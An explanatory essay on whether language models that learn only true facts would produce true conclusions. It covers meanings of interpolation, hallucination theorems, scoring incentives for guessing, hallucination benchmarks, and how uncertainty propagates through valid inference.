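# Interpolation between established facts in language models: whether true premises lead to true conclusions

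## What does it mean for a language model to interpolate between facts?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text. At each position, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that actually followed, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more probable. The weights can come to favour "Paris" after "The capital of France is" because this improves predictions on similar sentences, without anyone entering the fact by hand. Whatever a model can recall without help from the prompt is encoded in its weights, and researchers call it stored knowledge.

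Most models that people talk to have gone through a further stage, called fine-tuning. *Are language models rational?* (2024) separates pre-trained models, which only assign probabilities learned from the training text, from models that developers then fine-tune, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Fine-tuning shifts the probabilities toward answers that earn more reward. Raters may favor true answers, but they may favor other qualities too.

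Inside the network, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers that defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them using information from earlier tokens. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces the next token, which the model appends to the text before running again. Many concepts, such as gender or capital cities, correspond to directions in this space. *Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) explains that the angle between a text's vector and the "male" direction measures how strongly the text contains that concept.

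A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much step-by-step work a model can do before it produces the next token. A model can get around this limit by writing intermediate steps before its answer, because each step becomes input to later forward passes. These written steps are called a chain of thought. Combining facts inside the network, without writing out any steps, is called latent reasoning. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report linked the past year's progress to models that use more computing power on intermediate steps.

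"At what temperature does heptane boil?" is a one-hop question, because answering it requires only the fact that heptane boils at 98 °C. "At what temperature does the straight-chain alkane with seven carbon atoms boil?" is a two-hop question, because answering it also requires the fact that this alkane is heptane. Heptane is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but does not appear in the question. Both facts may appear many times in a model's training data even if the question never does. The claim that models "interpolate" is a proposed explanation of how they answer such questions.

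### The claim

One strong version of the claim is that language models interpolate between significant falsehoods and truths, whereas a reliable reasoner would interpolate only between truths. On this view, falsehoods in the training text lead to false answers. The implied remedy is to give the model only truths to work from, so that its answers would be true.

*Truthful AI* (2021) pointed out that language models are trained to predict the next word of documents written by people, who often write untruths, so a model that does this well will write untruths in the same contexts. *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced a set of questions designed to draw out these "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers that a model gives because people commonly give them. The paper distinguished them from errors such as incorrect multiplication, which come from learning the text too poorly. It expected larger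 models to make fewer errors of this second kind but to repeat misconceptions more. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) challenges, or at least complicates, this explanation by reporting that models trained on contradictory answers still tend to prefer the correct one.

Training only on correct statements looks like a shakier remedy. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that a model trained this way should still be expected to give some false statements a high probability. In the essay *anti slop interventions*, Abram Demski asks for more than accurate training data. Demski wants a system to apply what it knows in one context to every other context where it matters, and to prefer a valid step to a convenient answer. Demski also sees a problem with the training objective, because a model has a single probability distribution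 over text, which doesn't separate doubt about the facts from doubt about how to phrase the next sentence.

Whether true inputs are enough to produce true conclusions depends almost entirely on what "interpolate" means. People use the word for at least three different things, besides a geometric sense that causes separate problems.

### Between two points, and inside a hull

Interpolation originally meant estimating an unseen case from known cases on either side of it. For example, if we know only that pentane, an alkane with five carbon atoms, boils at 36 °C and that heptane, with seven, boils at 98 °C, we can plot boiling point against number of carbon atoms and draw a straight line between the two points. The line gives 67 °C for hexane, which has six carbon atoms and actually boils at 69 °C. Extrapolation extends the line beyond the known cases. This works tolerably for octane, which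 has one more carbon atom than heptane (129 °C, against a true 126 °C), but for methane, which has four fewer than pentane, it gives −88 °C, when the true boiling point is about −162 °C. Interpolation owes its good reputation to examples like this, where known points on both sides constrain the estimate as long as the curve between them is smooth.

The distinction is hard to apply to language, and authors disagree about which word fits. Cao (2025), in *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate*, traces the terms to the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Norbert Wiener around 1940. Wiener worked on predicting a missile's next position from its earlier ones, and treated a message as the same kind of series. On this view, a model that adds the next word is always extrapolating, and a made-up citation is a result of the method working as designed, since it is a plausible continuation. Tayyar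 Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, also use "extrapolation". In their example, a model completes the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" with 12, although 11 is what nearly always follows "8 + 3" in ordinary text. The examples in the prompt direct the model to a pattern (add the numbers, then add one), and the model extends what it learned in training from there. On their account, a hallucination, which is a plausible false statement presented as fact, is an extrapolation that falls outside the range of correct answers.

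Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG suggests that the model interpolates. An image program fills in a missing pixel from the neighbouring pixels, which is interpolation in the textbook sense. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply to Chiang, argues that training instead compresses text by removing the randomness from human writing, much as a factory removes water from orange juice, and that the model later adds randomness back.

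A strict definition of "between" that works in any number of dimensions could settle whether a case is interpolation or extrapolation. The usual definition relies on the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. For nails in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. For training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it consists of every weighted average $\lambda_1 x_1 + \dots + \lambda_N x_N$ whose weights are zero or positive and add up to one. A new case counts as interpolation if it is inside the hull and as extrapolation if it is outside. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) used this definition and noted that, under it, any generalisation requires extrapolation when the data vary in many independent ways.

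Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, built a whole argument on that remark. Its centrepiece is a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. Draw $N$ training points at random, uniformly, from a ball in $d$ dimensions, then draw one more point $x$. As $d$ grows,

$$P(x \text{ lies in the hull}) \to \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N > 2^{d/2}/d \\ 0 & \text{if } N < 2^{d/2}/d. \end{cases}$$

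The threshold grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, from about 11 trillion points at 100 dimensions to about 6 × 10²⁷ at 200. The theorem concerns the limit of large $d$, so these figures give only the order of magnitude. The threshold grows this fast because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. The outermost 5% of the radius holds about 10% of the area of a flat disc, but more than 99% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball. Almost every new point therefore lies close to the edge, beyond any average of the old ones.

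Balestriero and colleagues also ran the check on real data, using photographs and handwritten digits. In one experiment, they described each image in ImageNet, which has about a million training images, by the 512 numbers that a trained network computes for it. When they used 10 of those numbers, picked at random, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers, 26% did, and with 30, only 1%. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* reports a similar result for a 64-number description. Yet such networks classify new images well. If nearly all the images they classify correctly lie outside the hull, then being outside it does not prevent correct classification. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that this definition of interpolation is a poor indicator of how well a model generalises, and called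 for a better one.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disagreed with part of this because whether a point lies inside the hull depends on the coordinates used to describe it. For example, points scattered around a circle each lie outside the hull of the others when described by horizontal and vertical position, but nearly all lie between two neighbours when described by angle. Bonnasse-Gahot looked for such a shorter description inside small image classifiers by replacing the 128 numbers of the last hidden layer with an autoencoder. This is a network that squeezes data through a few numbers and then rebuilds the original. Eight numbers, sometimes four, preserved the classifier's accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in that squeezed space.

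Balestriero and colleagues had already warned about reducing dimensions this way. They ran eight popular dimension-reduction methods on the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Although each corner lies outside the hull of the others, the resulting two-dimensional plots showed corners surrounded by other corners. Bonnasse-Gahot's reduction is more defensible than these plots because its few numbers kept the information the classifier needed. But whether a case is "inside" then depends on the description one chooses, not only on the case.

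Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful comparison used 16 numbers to describe each image, which put about half the test images inside the hull and half outside. Whether an image fell inside the hull did not reliably predict whether it was classified correctly. Its distance to the nearest training example was a much better predictor, both inside the hull and outside it. Having a similar training example seems to help a network, whether or not other examples enclose the new case. But this work all concerns images, and mostly small classifiers, and nobody in this exchange tested a language model or a factual statement.

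The hull nevertheless has a life in arguments about whether language models can produce new knowledge. The picture goes like this. A model has a finite vocabulary and reads a limited length of text, so there is a finite (though absurdly large) number of texts it could ever read or write, and each occupies a point in its vector space. The training texts span a hull. A proof that nobody has written yet already has its place somewhere in that space, and the question of machine creativity becomes the question of whether the place lies inside the hull, just outside, or far away. It is an appealing picture, and a flexible one, since training sets the vectors and more training could move a distant point inside. But if texts behave at all like images, nearly every new text lies outside the hull, tomorrow's shopping list along with the unwritten proof. "Models only interpolate" is then false in the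 geometric sense, and "models extrapolate" is true of them on their dullest days. (François Chollet's better-known criticism, that models retrieve and interpolate, concerns how far they get from familiar cases, and the theorem leaves it untouched.)

A more basic problem with using geometry for facts is that a position in space has no truth value. "Heptane boils at 98 °C" and "heptane boils at 89 °C" contain almost the same tokens, but the second is false.

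### Blending, guessing and deriving

Only the remaining senses matter for the claim. They differ even when applied to two simple facts: at normal pressure, pentane boils at 36 °C and heptane at 98 °C.

**Blending representations** means mixing the vectors themselves. The average of the vectors for "pentane" and "heptane" is a new vector, which may not match any word. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) adapted existing models to accept such vectors without changing any weights. They found that points between two words are meaningful to the model. For example, it treats a point somewhere between "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, and whether that animal meows depends on the point's position. They also blended quantities. Each token normally has a weight of one when the network averages over the text so far, and the team lowered that weight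 for four repetitions of the word "apple". As they did, Llama 3's answer to how many fruits the sentence mentioned moved smoothly from four to three, two and one. In *dream truth and good*, Demski suggested training models with a vector for each author, so that one could blend several authors.

Blending the vectors for pentane and heptane, though, produces a list of numbers that may or may not resemble hexane's vector. Only a statement the model goes on to produce can be true or false.

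**Guessing a missing fact from similar facts** produces a statement. For example, the boiling points of pentane (36 °C) and heptane (98 °C) give the estimate from the graph, "hexane boils at 67 °C". Both inputs are true, but the output is false by two degrees, though that is close enough for most purposes. The guess is good only because boiling points in this series follow a pattern, which the two input facts don't guarantee. Without a pattern, true inputs don't help, so knowing two strangers' birthdays is no use for guessing a third stranger's.

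**Deriving a conclusion from premises** is different again, because the conclusion must be true if the premises are. At normal pressure, each of these substances is a vapour above its boiling point and not below it. Together with the boiling points of pentane and heptane, this implies that at 80 °C pentane is a vapour and heptane is not. Logicians call such a step valid, or truth-preserving. Similarly, the answer to the two-hop question about the alkane with seven carbon atoms follows from "that alkane is heptane" and "heptane boils at 98 °C", without any estimation.

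Suppose a web page wrongly gives heptane's boiling point as 102 °C and the model learns that figure. Its guess for hexane becomes the midpoint of 36 and 102, which is 69 °C, the correct value. The false input makes the guess more accurate because its error happens to cancel the error of assuming a straight line. The derivation has no error of its own to offset the false input, so it leads to the false conclusion that heptane is not yet a vapour at 100 °C.

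Interpolating "only between truths" guarantees a true conclusion only when the model derives that conclusion from the facts. When the model guesses, true inputs usually help but don't guarantee a true answer, and how well the pattern fits the missing fact matters at least as much. The advice has no clear meaning for blended vectors. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* warns that true training text would not stop false output. This is reasonable for a system that guesses, but it would not apply to one that only derived conclusions and made no mistakes.

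A model's answer rarely shows which process produced it. A model that answers "98 °C" when asked for the boiling point of the straight-chain alkane with seven carbon atoms may have identified the compound as heptane and recalled its boiling point, guessed from neighbouring alkanes and happened to be right, or used a shortcut, such as having seen the same question and answer in a chemistry quiz. To distinguish these processes, an experimenter has to control what the model has seen, for instance by teaching it facts about things that do not exist, or trace its computation from layer to layer.

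## When is a guess from similar facts likely to be true?

A straight line between pentane and heptane gives a boiling point for hexane that is about two degrees too low. More facts of the same kind improve the guess. Butane, with four carbon atoms, boils at −0.5 °C, pentane at 36.1 °C, heptane at 98.4 °C and octane at 125.7 °C. A smooth curve (a cubic) through those four points gives, for six carbon atoms,

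$$\tfrac{2}{3}(36.1 + 98.4) - \tfrac{1}{6}(-0.5 + 125.7) = 68.8\ ^\circ\mathrm{C}.$$

Hexane's measured boiling point is 68.7 °C. This is a regular fact, meaning one that a person or a model can work out from a pattern in other facts.

The same substances show how such a guess can go wrong. Pentane melts at about −130 °C and heptane at about −91 °C, which suggests roughly −110 °C for hexane. Hexane actually melts at −95 °C, about 15 degrees higher. Chains with an even number of carbon atoms pack more neatly into a crystal than chains with an odd number, so melting points rise in alternating small and large steps as the chain grows. Someone who knew this would instead use butane (−138 °C) and octane (−57 °C), whose midpoint is about −98 °C. They are further from hexane in length but give a better guess because, like hexane, they have an even number of carbon atoms.

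Strangers' birthdays have no such pattern. If Anna was born on 4 March and Ben on 20 March, the midpoint, 12 March, is no likelier than any other date to be the birthday of a third stranger, Carla. Its chance is about one in 365. A thousand more strangers' birthdays would hardly help. Carla's birthday is an arbitrary fact, which no pattern in the other facts reveals. (This depends on what else one knows. If Carla is Ben's twin, his birthday all but settles hers.)

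Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, based a theory of hallucination on the distinction between regular and arbitrary facts. They call regular facts systematic and give the example that 572 is less than 120,523. Their example of an arbitrary fact is a post about who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday, and why. They found no statistical reason for a model to make errors on systematic facts.

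Models do make such errors, though, because a pattern helps only a model that has learned it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. Counting letters is a very regular task, but a model receives the word as tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which hide most of the letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

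A guess from true facts is therefore reliable only where the model has learned the pattern that they follow.

### Blending the representations themselves

Blending vectors tests interpolation more literally. Marro and colleagues found that Llama 3 treats any blend of the vectors for "apples" and "bananas" as a fruit, and blends of "cats" and "dogs" as animals. So far this looks like ordinary interpolation, where a property that both ends share also holds in between.

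The results for colour were different. The models gave "red" for apples and "yellow" for bananas, but several, including Llama 3 and Mistral, gave "green" as the most common colour of something in between. Marro and colleagues take this to mean that these models represent an in-between fruit with its own colour. A simpler explanation is that apples and bananas are both often green, so blending them strengthens the second most likely answer for each. Either way, no such fruit exists, so there is no fact to check the answer against.

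Marro and colleagues then checked how often this happens. For 50 pairs of objects, they asked yes-or-no questions about four properties, moving from one object to the other in 40 steps by taking exact weighted averages of the inputs. If a model simply interpolated, its probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" would each stay between their values at the two ends. In about 21% of the usable cases, at least one of these probabilities fell outside that range by five percentage points or more. The share varied from about 10% for Gemma 2 to 32% for Llama 3.

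Image generators offer a clearer example of false blends. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it creates a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained one on simple black-and-white pictures with three columns. Each column had a one-half probability of being empty. Otherwise, the left column held a triangle, the middle one a square, and the right one a pentagon. A small fraction of the generated pictures contained the same shape twice, which never happened in the training pictures.

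To find out why, Aithal and colleagues replaced the pictures with single numbers. They trained a model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three tight clusters, centred on 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The point 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so real data almost never fall there. Yet when the team drew 100 million numbers from the trained model, some landed in the gaps. More training data made these errors rarer. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 left far fewer samples in the wider gap. With 25 clusters in a square grid, the false samples lay only between clusters that were nearest neighbours.

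This happens because the network learns a smooth function. At each step, the model estimates which way to push a noisy sample so that it ends up somewhere likely. The correct push is toward the nearer cluster, so it reverses abruptly at the midpoint between two clusters. The network learns a smoothed version of this jump, with only a weak push near the midpoint, so a few samples remain there. The same smoothness made the boiling-point guess work, but it causes errors here because the network learns a gradual transition where the real data have a gap.

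Aithal and colleagues propose that the same mechanism causes the extra fingers in generated pictures of hands. A model they trained on 5,000 good photographs of hands produced hands with too many or too few fingers. This is weaker evidence than the result for three clusters of numbers, where the correct push is known, because nobody knows the correct push for photographs of hands. They also found that, during the last steps of cleaning, the model's estimate of the finished image fluctuated more for impossible samples than for possible ones. Filtering on this fluctuation removed over 95% of the impossible samples in the artificial datasets and kept 96% of the rest.

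If a language model has no information about Carla's birthday, it can spread its probability over many dates, but it cannot print a date halfway between two tokens. Sampling picks one date, and the result looks like any other birthday.

### Why error-free text still leads to errors

According to Kalai and Vempala, how often this should happen depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Their version for language models compares the probability a model gives to pieces of information with how often such information occurs in real text. Training pushes a model toward calibration because adjusting its probabilities to correct a mismatch would improve its predictions.

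Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the most general form of the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They show that generating true statements is at least as hard, in a precise sense, as telling them from false ones.

Take all the plausible statements of some kind, and divide them into a set $V$ of valid statements and a set $E$ of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. Now make a quiz in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and the other half are errors, drawn evenly from $E$. Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives every statement a probability. If that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, the model's answer counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". Kalai and colleagues prove that

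$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}$ is the share of the quiz it gets wrong. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the frequency of those statements in the training distribution.

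The proof covers two kinds of labeling mistake. If the model labels an error as valid, it must give that error a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice the error's share of the quiz, $1/(2|E|)$, and it will generate the error that often. If a calibrated model instead labels some valid statements as errors, it places as much total probability below the threshold as those statements have in real text. The valid statements there can account for only a little of that probability, at most $1/|E|$ each, so the rest must fall on errors.

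If a person never appears in the training text, a model cannot tell their true birthday from the 364 false ones. It does little better than chance on the quiz, so $\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}$ is close to one half and $\text{err}$ is close to one. If a calibrated model gives a date for such a person, it will nearly always be wrong.

Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed can also estimate how often a model will face questions like that. If 20% of the entries in a sample are things that occur in it exactly once, the next draw has about a 20% chance of being something new. Similarly, the share of entries that are facts seen only once estimates how often a model will be asked about a fact it has never seen.

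Kalai and colleagues combine the two ideas in a theorem about arbitrary facts. It assumes that

- each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of equally likely options, independently of the answers to all other questions;
- there is only one way to write each answer, and "I don't know" is also acceptable;
- the training data consist of $N$ independent question-and-answer pairs, with no errors, and the test questions come from the same distribution.

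Let $s$ be the number of questions that appear in the training data exactly once with an answer (not counting "I don't know"), divided by $N$. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E|$ is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Kalai and colleagues sum this up with an example. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pre-training should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full formula shows how much data this takes. With $s = 0.20$, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, 100 million training examples give a lower bound of

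$$0.200 - 0.005 - 0.015 = 0.180,$$

or 18%. With one million examples, the bound falls to about 8%, and with ten thousand it drops below zero and tells us nothing. The theorem also has an upper half. Some calibrated model achieves an error rate of at most $s$ plus a small term, which comes to about 20% for 100 million examples. With enough data, then, the share of facts seen once is close to the best error rate that a calibrated model can reach in this setting.

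The theorem assumes training data with no falsehoods, so it quantifies the warning in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that true training text would not prevent false output. Falsehoods in the training text add more errors, but removing them all would not eliminate this source of error. Adding examples of "I don't know" would not eliminate it either, because a calibrated model declines to answer as often as people do in its training text, and people who write about birthdays mostly know them.

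The theorem's assumptions limit what it covers, because few real facts are as patternless as independent random draws. A surname or an occupation, for example, often narrows down a person's birthplace or age. The bound also doesn't explain errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, which fits the theory because capitals appear so often. But early chatbots were notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though most references appear repeatedly because authors publicise their work. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the network storing titles less reliably than a database would.

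### Ways out, and why models keep guessing

"Calibrated language models must hallucinate" is meant to apply only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem does not rule out this system because its outputs do not match the statistics of ordinary text, so $\delta$ is large. A summary by OpenAI, where most of the authors worked, *Why language models hallucinate*, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

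Abstaining makes a model uncalibrated in the theorem's sense, which concerns how often it produces each kind of text. This matters little to someone who wants answers. A model can accurately estimate internally that it has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, and decline to answer for that reason. Fine-tuning can teach a model to do this, but it can also distort the estimates. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers.

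A model can also avoid guessing by using retrieval, which means looking facts up instead of recalling them. Kalai and Vempala's analysis supports consulting a database of facts, even one built entirely from the training text, because a database can store a fact that appears only once. But a search cannot find a birthday that nobody has published, so even a model with perfect retrieval would need to recognise when it had found nothing.

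Kalai and colleagues argue that fine-tuned models still guess because of how they are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, and abstaining earns zero, so guessing gives a higher expected score even with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

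This affects comparisons between real models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalties for wrong answers, with the penalty written into the question. Suppose that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The average gain from answering is then

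$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

They tested how such scoring would change a developer's choice about a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the method lowered accuracy on SimpleQA from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, it raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52. Accuracy also fell and the penalized score also rose for the other three models in the test, from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. When the team stated penalties of three or nine points in the question, all four models scored below zero without the double check, which is worse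 than if they had never answered.

The incentive is therefore real, but the experiment does not show how much of the guessing it causes. Nobody trained two otherwise identical models, one for accuracy and one for penalised scores, and compared them. Developers also have commercial reasons to prefer a model that always gives an answer.

### How often current models guess wrong

At least one prominent leaderboard now penalizes wrong guesses. The overall index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives a 10% weight to accuracy on a 3,000-question knowledge test and a 5% weight to avoiding hallucination on the same test, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. With these weights, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and declines the rest would raise its expected score by guessing on one more question only if the guess had more than about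 a 56% chance of being right.

The test is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Its "hallucination rate" has an unusual definition:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines. It does not measure how often the model fails to give the correct answer. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 50%, although only 20% of its responses are wrong. A model that got 98 right and 2 wrong would have a rate of 100%.

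Leading models differ widely on this measure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest rates, at 4% and 11%. The firm reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort.

A model can answer fewer questions correctly than another and still have a lower hallucination rate, because it guesses less often. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, and Claude Opus 5.5 follows with 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Opus answers about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly.

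Hallucination rates have been falling, though a change in the test makes exact comparisons unreliable. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the first version of the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had more right answers than wrong ones, and the best net score was 13. In September 2026, still using the old version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had lowered the hallucination rate from 92% to 51% with only a modest rise in accuracy, so most of the improvement must have come from declining to answer. The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

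The rate is still an imperfect measure of guessing. It leaves out lucky guesses, which count as correct. It also doesn't distinguish wrong answers given with no relevant information from falsehoods the model confidently learned from its training text.

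## What must hold for inference to carry truth from premises to conclusion?

A valid argument cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. If its premises are also true, the argument is sound, so its conclusion is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and so all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were, but it isn't sound because the premises are false.

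False premises can also lead to a true conclusion. Suber gives an example in *Truth of Statements, Validity of Reasoning*: cats are birds and birds are mammals, so cats are mammals. Invalid reasoning can also reach a true conclusion. All popes live at the Vatican and John Paul II lived at the Vatican, but it doesn't follow that he was a pope, because the same reasoning would imply that every Swiss Guard who lives there is a pope.

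A correct answer from a model doesn't rule out a false premise or an invalid step. Suppose someone asks whether the straight-chain alkane with seven carbon atoms is a liquid at 20 °C. A model that mistakes this compound for octane will still answer correctly, because octane is also a liquid at that temperature. A wrong answer, however, shows that a premise was false or a step was invalid.

### Closure

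A set of beliefs is deductively closed if it contains everything that follows from its members. Nobody's beliefs are closed in this sense. If they were, anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved. Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, therefore works with a weaker principle: if you know one thing, and believe a second because the first implies it, you know the second too. The principle covers only conclusions that someone has drawn. A model can store two facts without storing what follows from them, and then has to work out the conclusion when someone asks.

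Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, applies a related idea to language models. He calls a model faithful if its evidence supports everything it outputs, and factual if that evidence is also correct, which resembles the distinction between valid and sound arguments. Like Kalai and colleagues, he proves that true training text does not guarantee true output. His reason is that a new sentence can be statistically similar to the training sentences but differ in meaning. He does not estimate how often a model would go wrong.

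Bouyamourn's remedy is to discard any output that does not paraphrase a claim for which the model has evidence. Paraphrase preserves truth, but the remedy is very restrictive. "The straight-chain alkane with seven carbon atoms boils at 98 °C" paraphrases neither of the two facts that imply it, so a strict filter would reject this valid two-hop answer.

### When the premises are uncertain

Soundness requires true premises, but people and models are rarely certain that their premises are true. Define the uncertainty $U$ of a statement as the probability that it is false. Patrick Suppes proved in 1966, and Ernest Adams later built a logic on, a simple result about valid arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), if premises $A_1, \dots, A_n$ together imply a conclusion $C$, then

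$$U(C) \le U(A_1) + \dots + U(A_n).$$

The conclusion is true whenever all the premises are, so it can be false only when at least one premise is false. The probability that it is false is therefore at most the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false. *The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) illustrates this with two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, laid lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. The matches have to overlap by at least 0.7. Likewise, if two statements have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7.

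Ten premises at 0.99 therefore guarantee that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.90. With twenty premises at 0.95, the uncertainties add up to 1, so the conclusion's probability can be as low as 0. For example, in a lottery with twenty tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.95 probability of losing. Yet the twenty statements that each ticket will lose together imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

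The lottery is an extreme case because exactly one of the twenty statements has to be false, so they cannot all be true. If the errors were independent, the probability that all twenty statements are true would be $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. If all twenty came from a single web page that was either entirely right or entirely wrong, the probability would be 0.95. Each premise is equally probable in all three cases, so the reliability of the individual premises does not determine the reliability of the conclusion.

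For an invalid argument, there is no such limit. In Edgington's example, Mary has a 90% chance of outscoring John in a test, and John has an 80% chance of outscoring Sue. Mary's chance of outscoring Sue is then at least 70%, because if Mary outscores John and John outscores Sue, Mary must outscore Sue. Beating someone at tennis doesn't carry over in this way, so if the same percentages are the chances that Mary beats John at tennis and that John beats Sue, you can consistently think that Mary has no chance against Sue.

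### The preface paradox

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, described an author who believes every statement in a new book but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Both beliefs seem reasonable, because the author has checked each statement and readers found errors in the author's earlier books. But the statements and the preface cannot all be true. If the book makes 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, the chance that it contains no errors is only about 5%.

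Makinson tentatively answered that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole collection is not. Edgington answered that belief comes in degrees, which fits the arithmetic better. Combining two well-supported beliefs loses little certainty, but repeating the step many times can lose nearly all of it. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), Makinson partly rehabilitated the rule that lets us join separate conclusions, treating it as "lossy".

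The paradox is a problem for any policy of accepting whatever is probable enough. Suppose a scoring rule makes it worthwhile for a model to answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If the model has an 80% chance of recalling each of two facts correctly, it should answer a question about either one. But if the errors are independent, it has only a 64% chance of getting both right, so it should usually decline a question that depends on both.

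### The baseline for two-hop questions

The same arithmetic gives a standard against which to judge models on two-hop questions. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the probabilities that a model correctly recalls the first and second facts. If recall errors are independent and the model never fails to combine the facts, its expected two-hop accuracy is

$$a_1 \times a_2.$$

This is the independence baseline. With one-hop accuracy of 0.97 for both facts, it is $0.97^2 = 0.9409$, or about 94%.

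Correlated errors hardly change this figure. By the sum rule, the probability of recalling both facts is at least 0.94, and it can't exceed 0.97. A model that answers only half of such two-hop questions correctly must therefore have some other problem. It may fail to retrieve a fact when the question doesn't name that fact's subject, or fail to combine the two facts.

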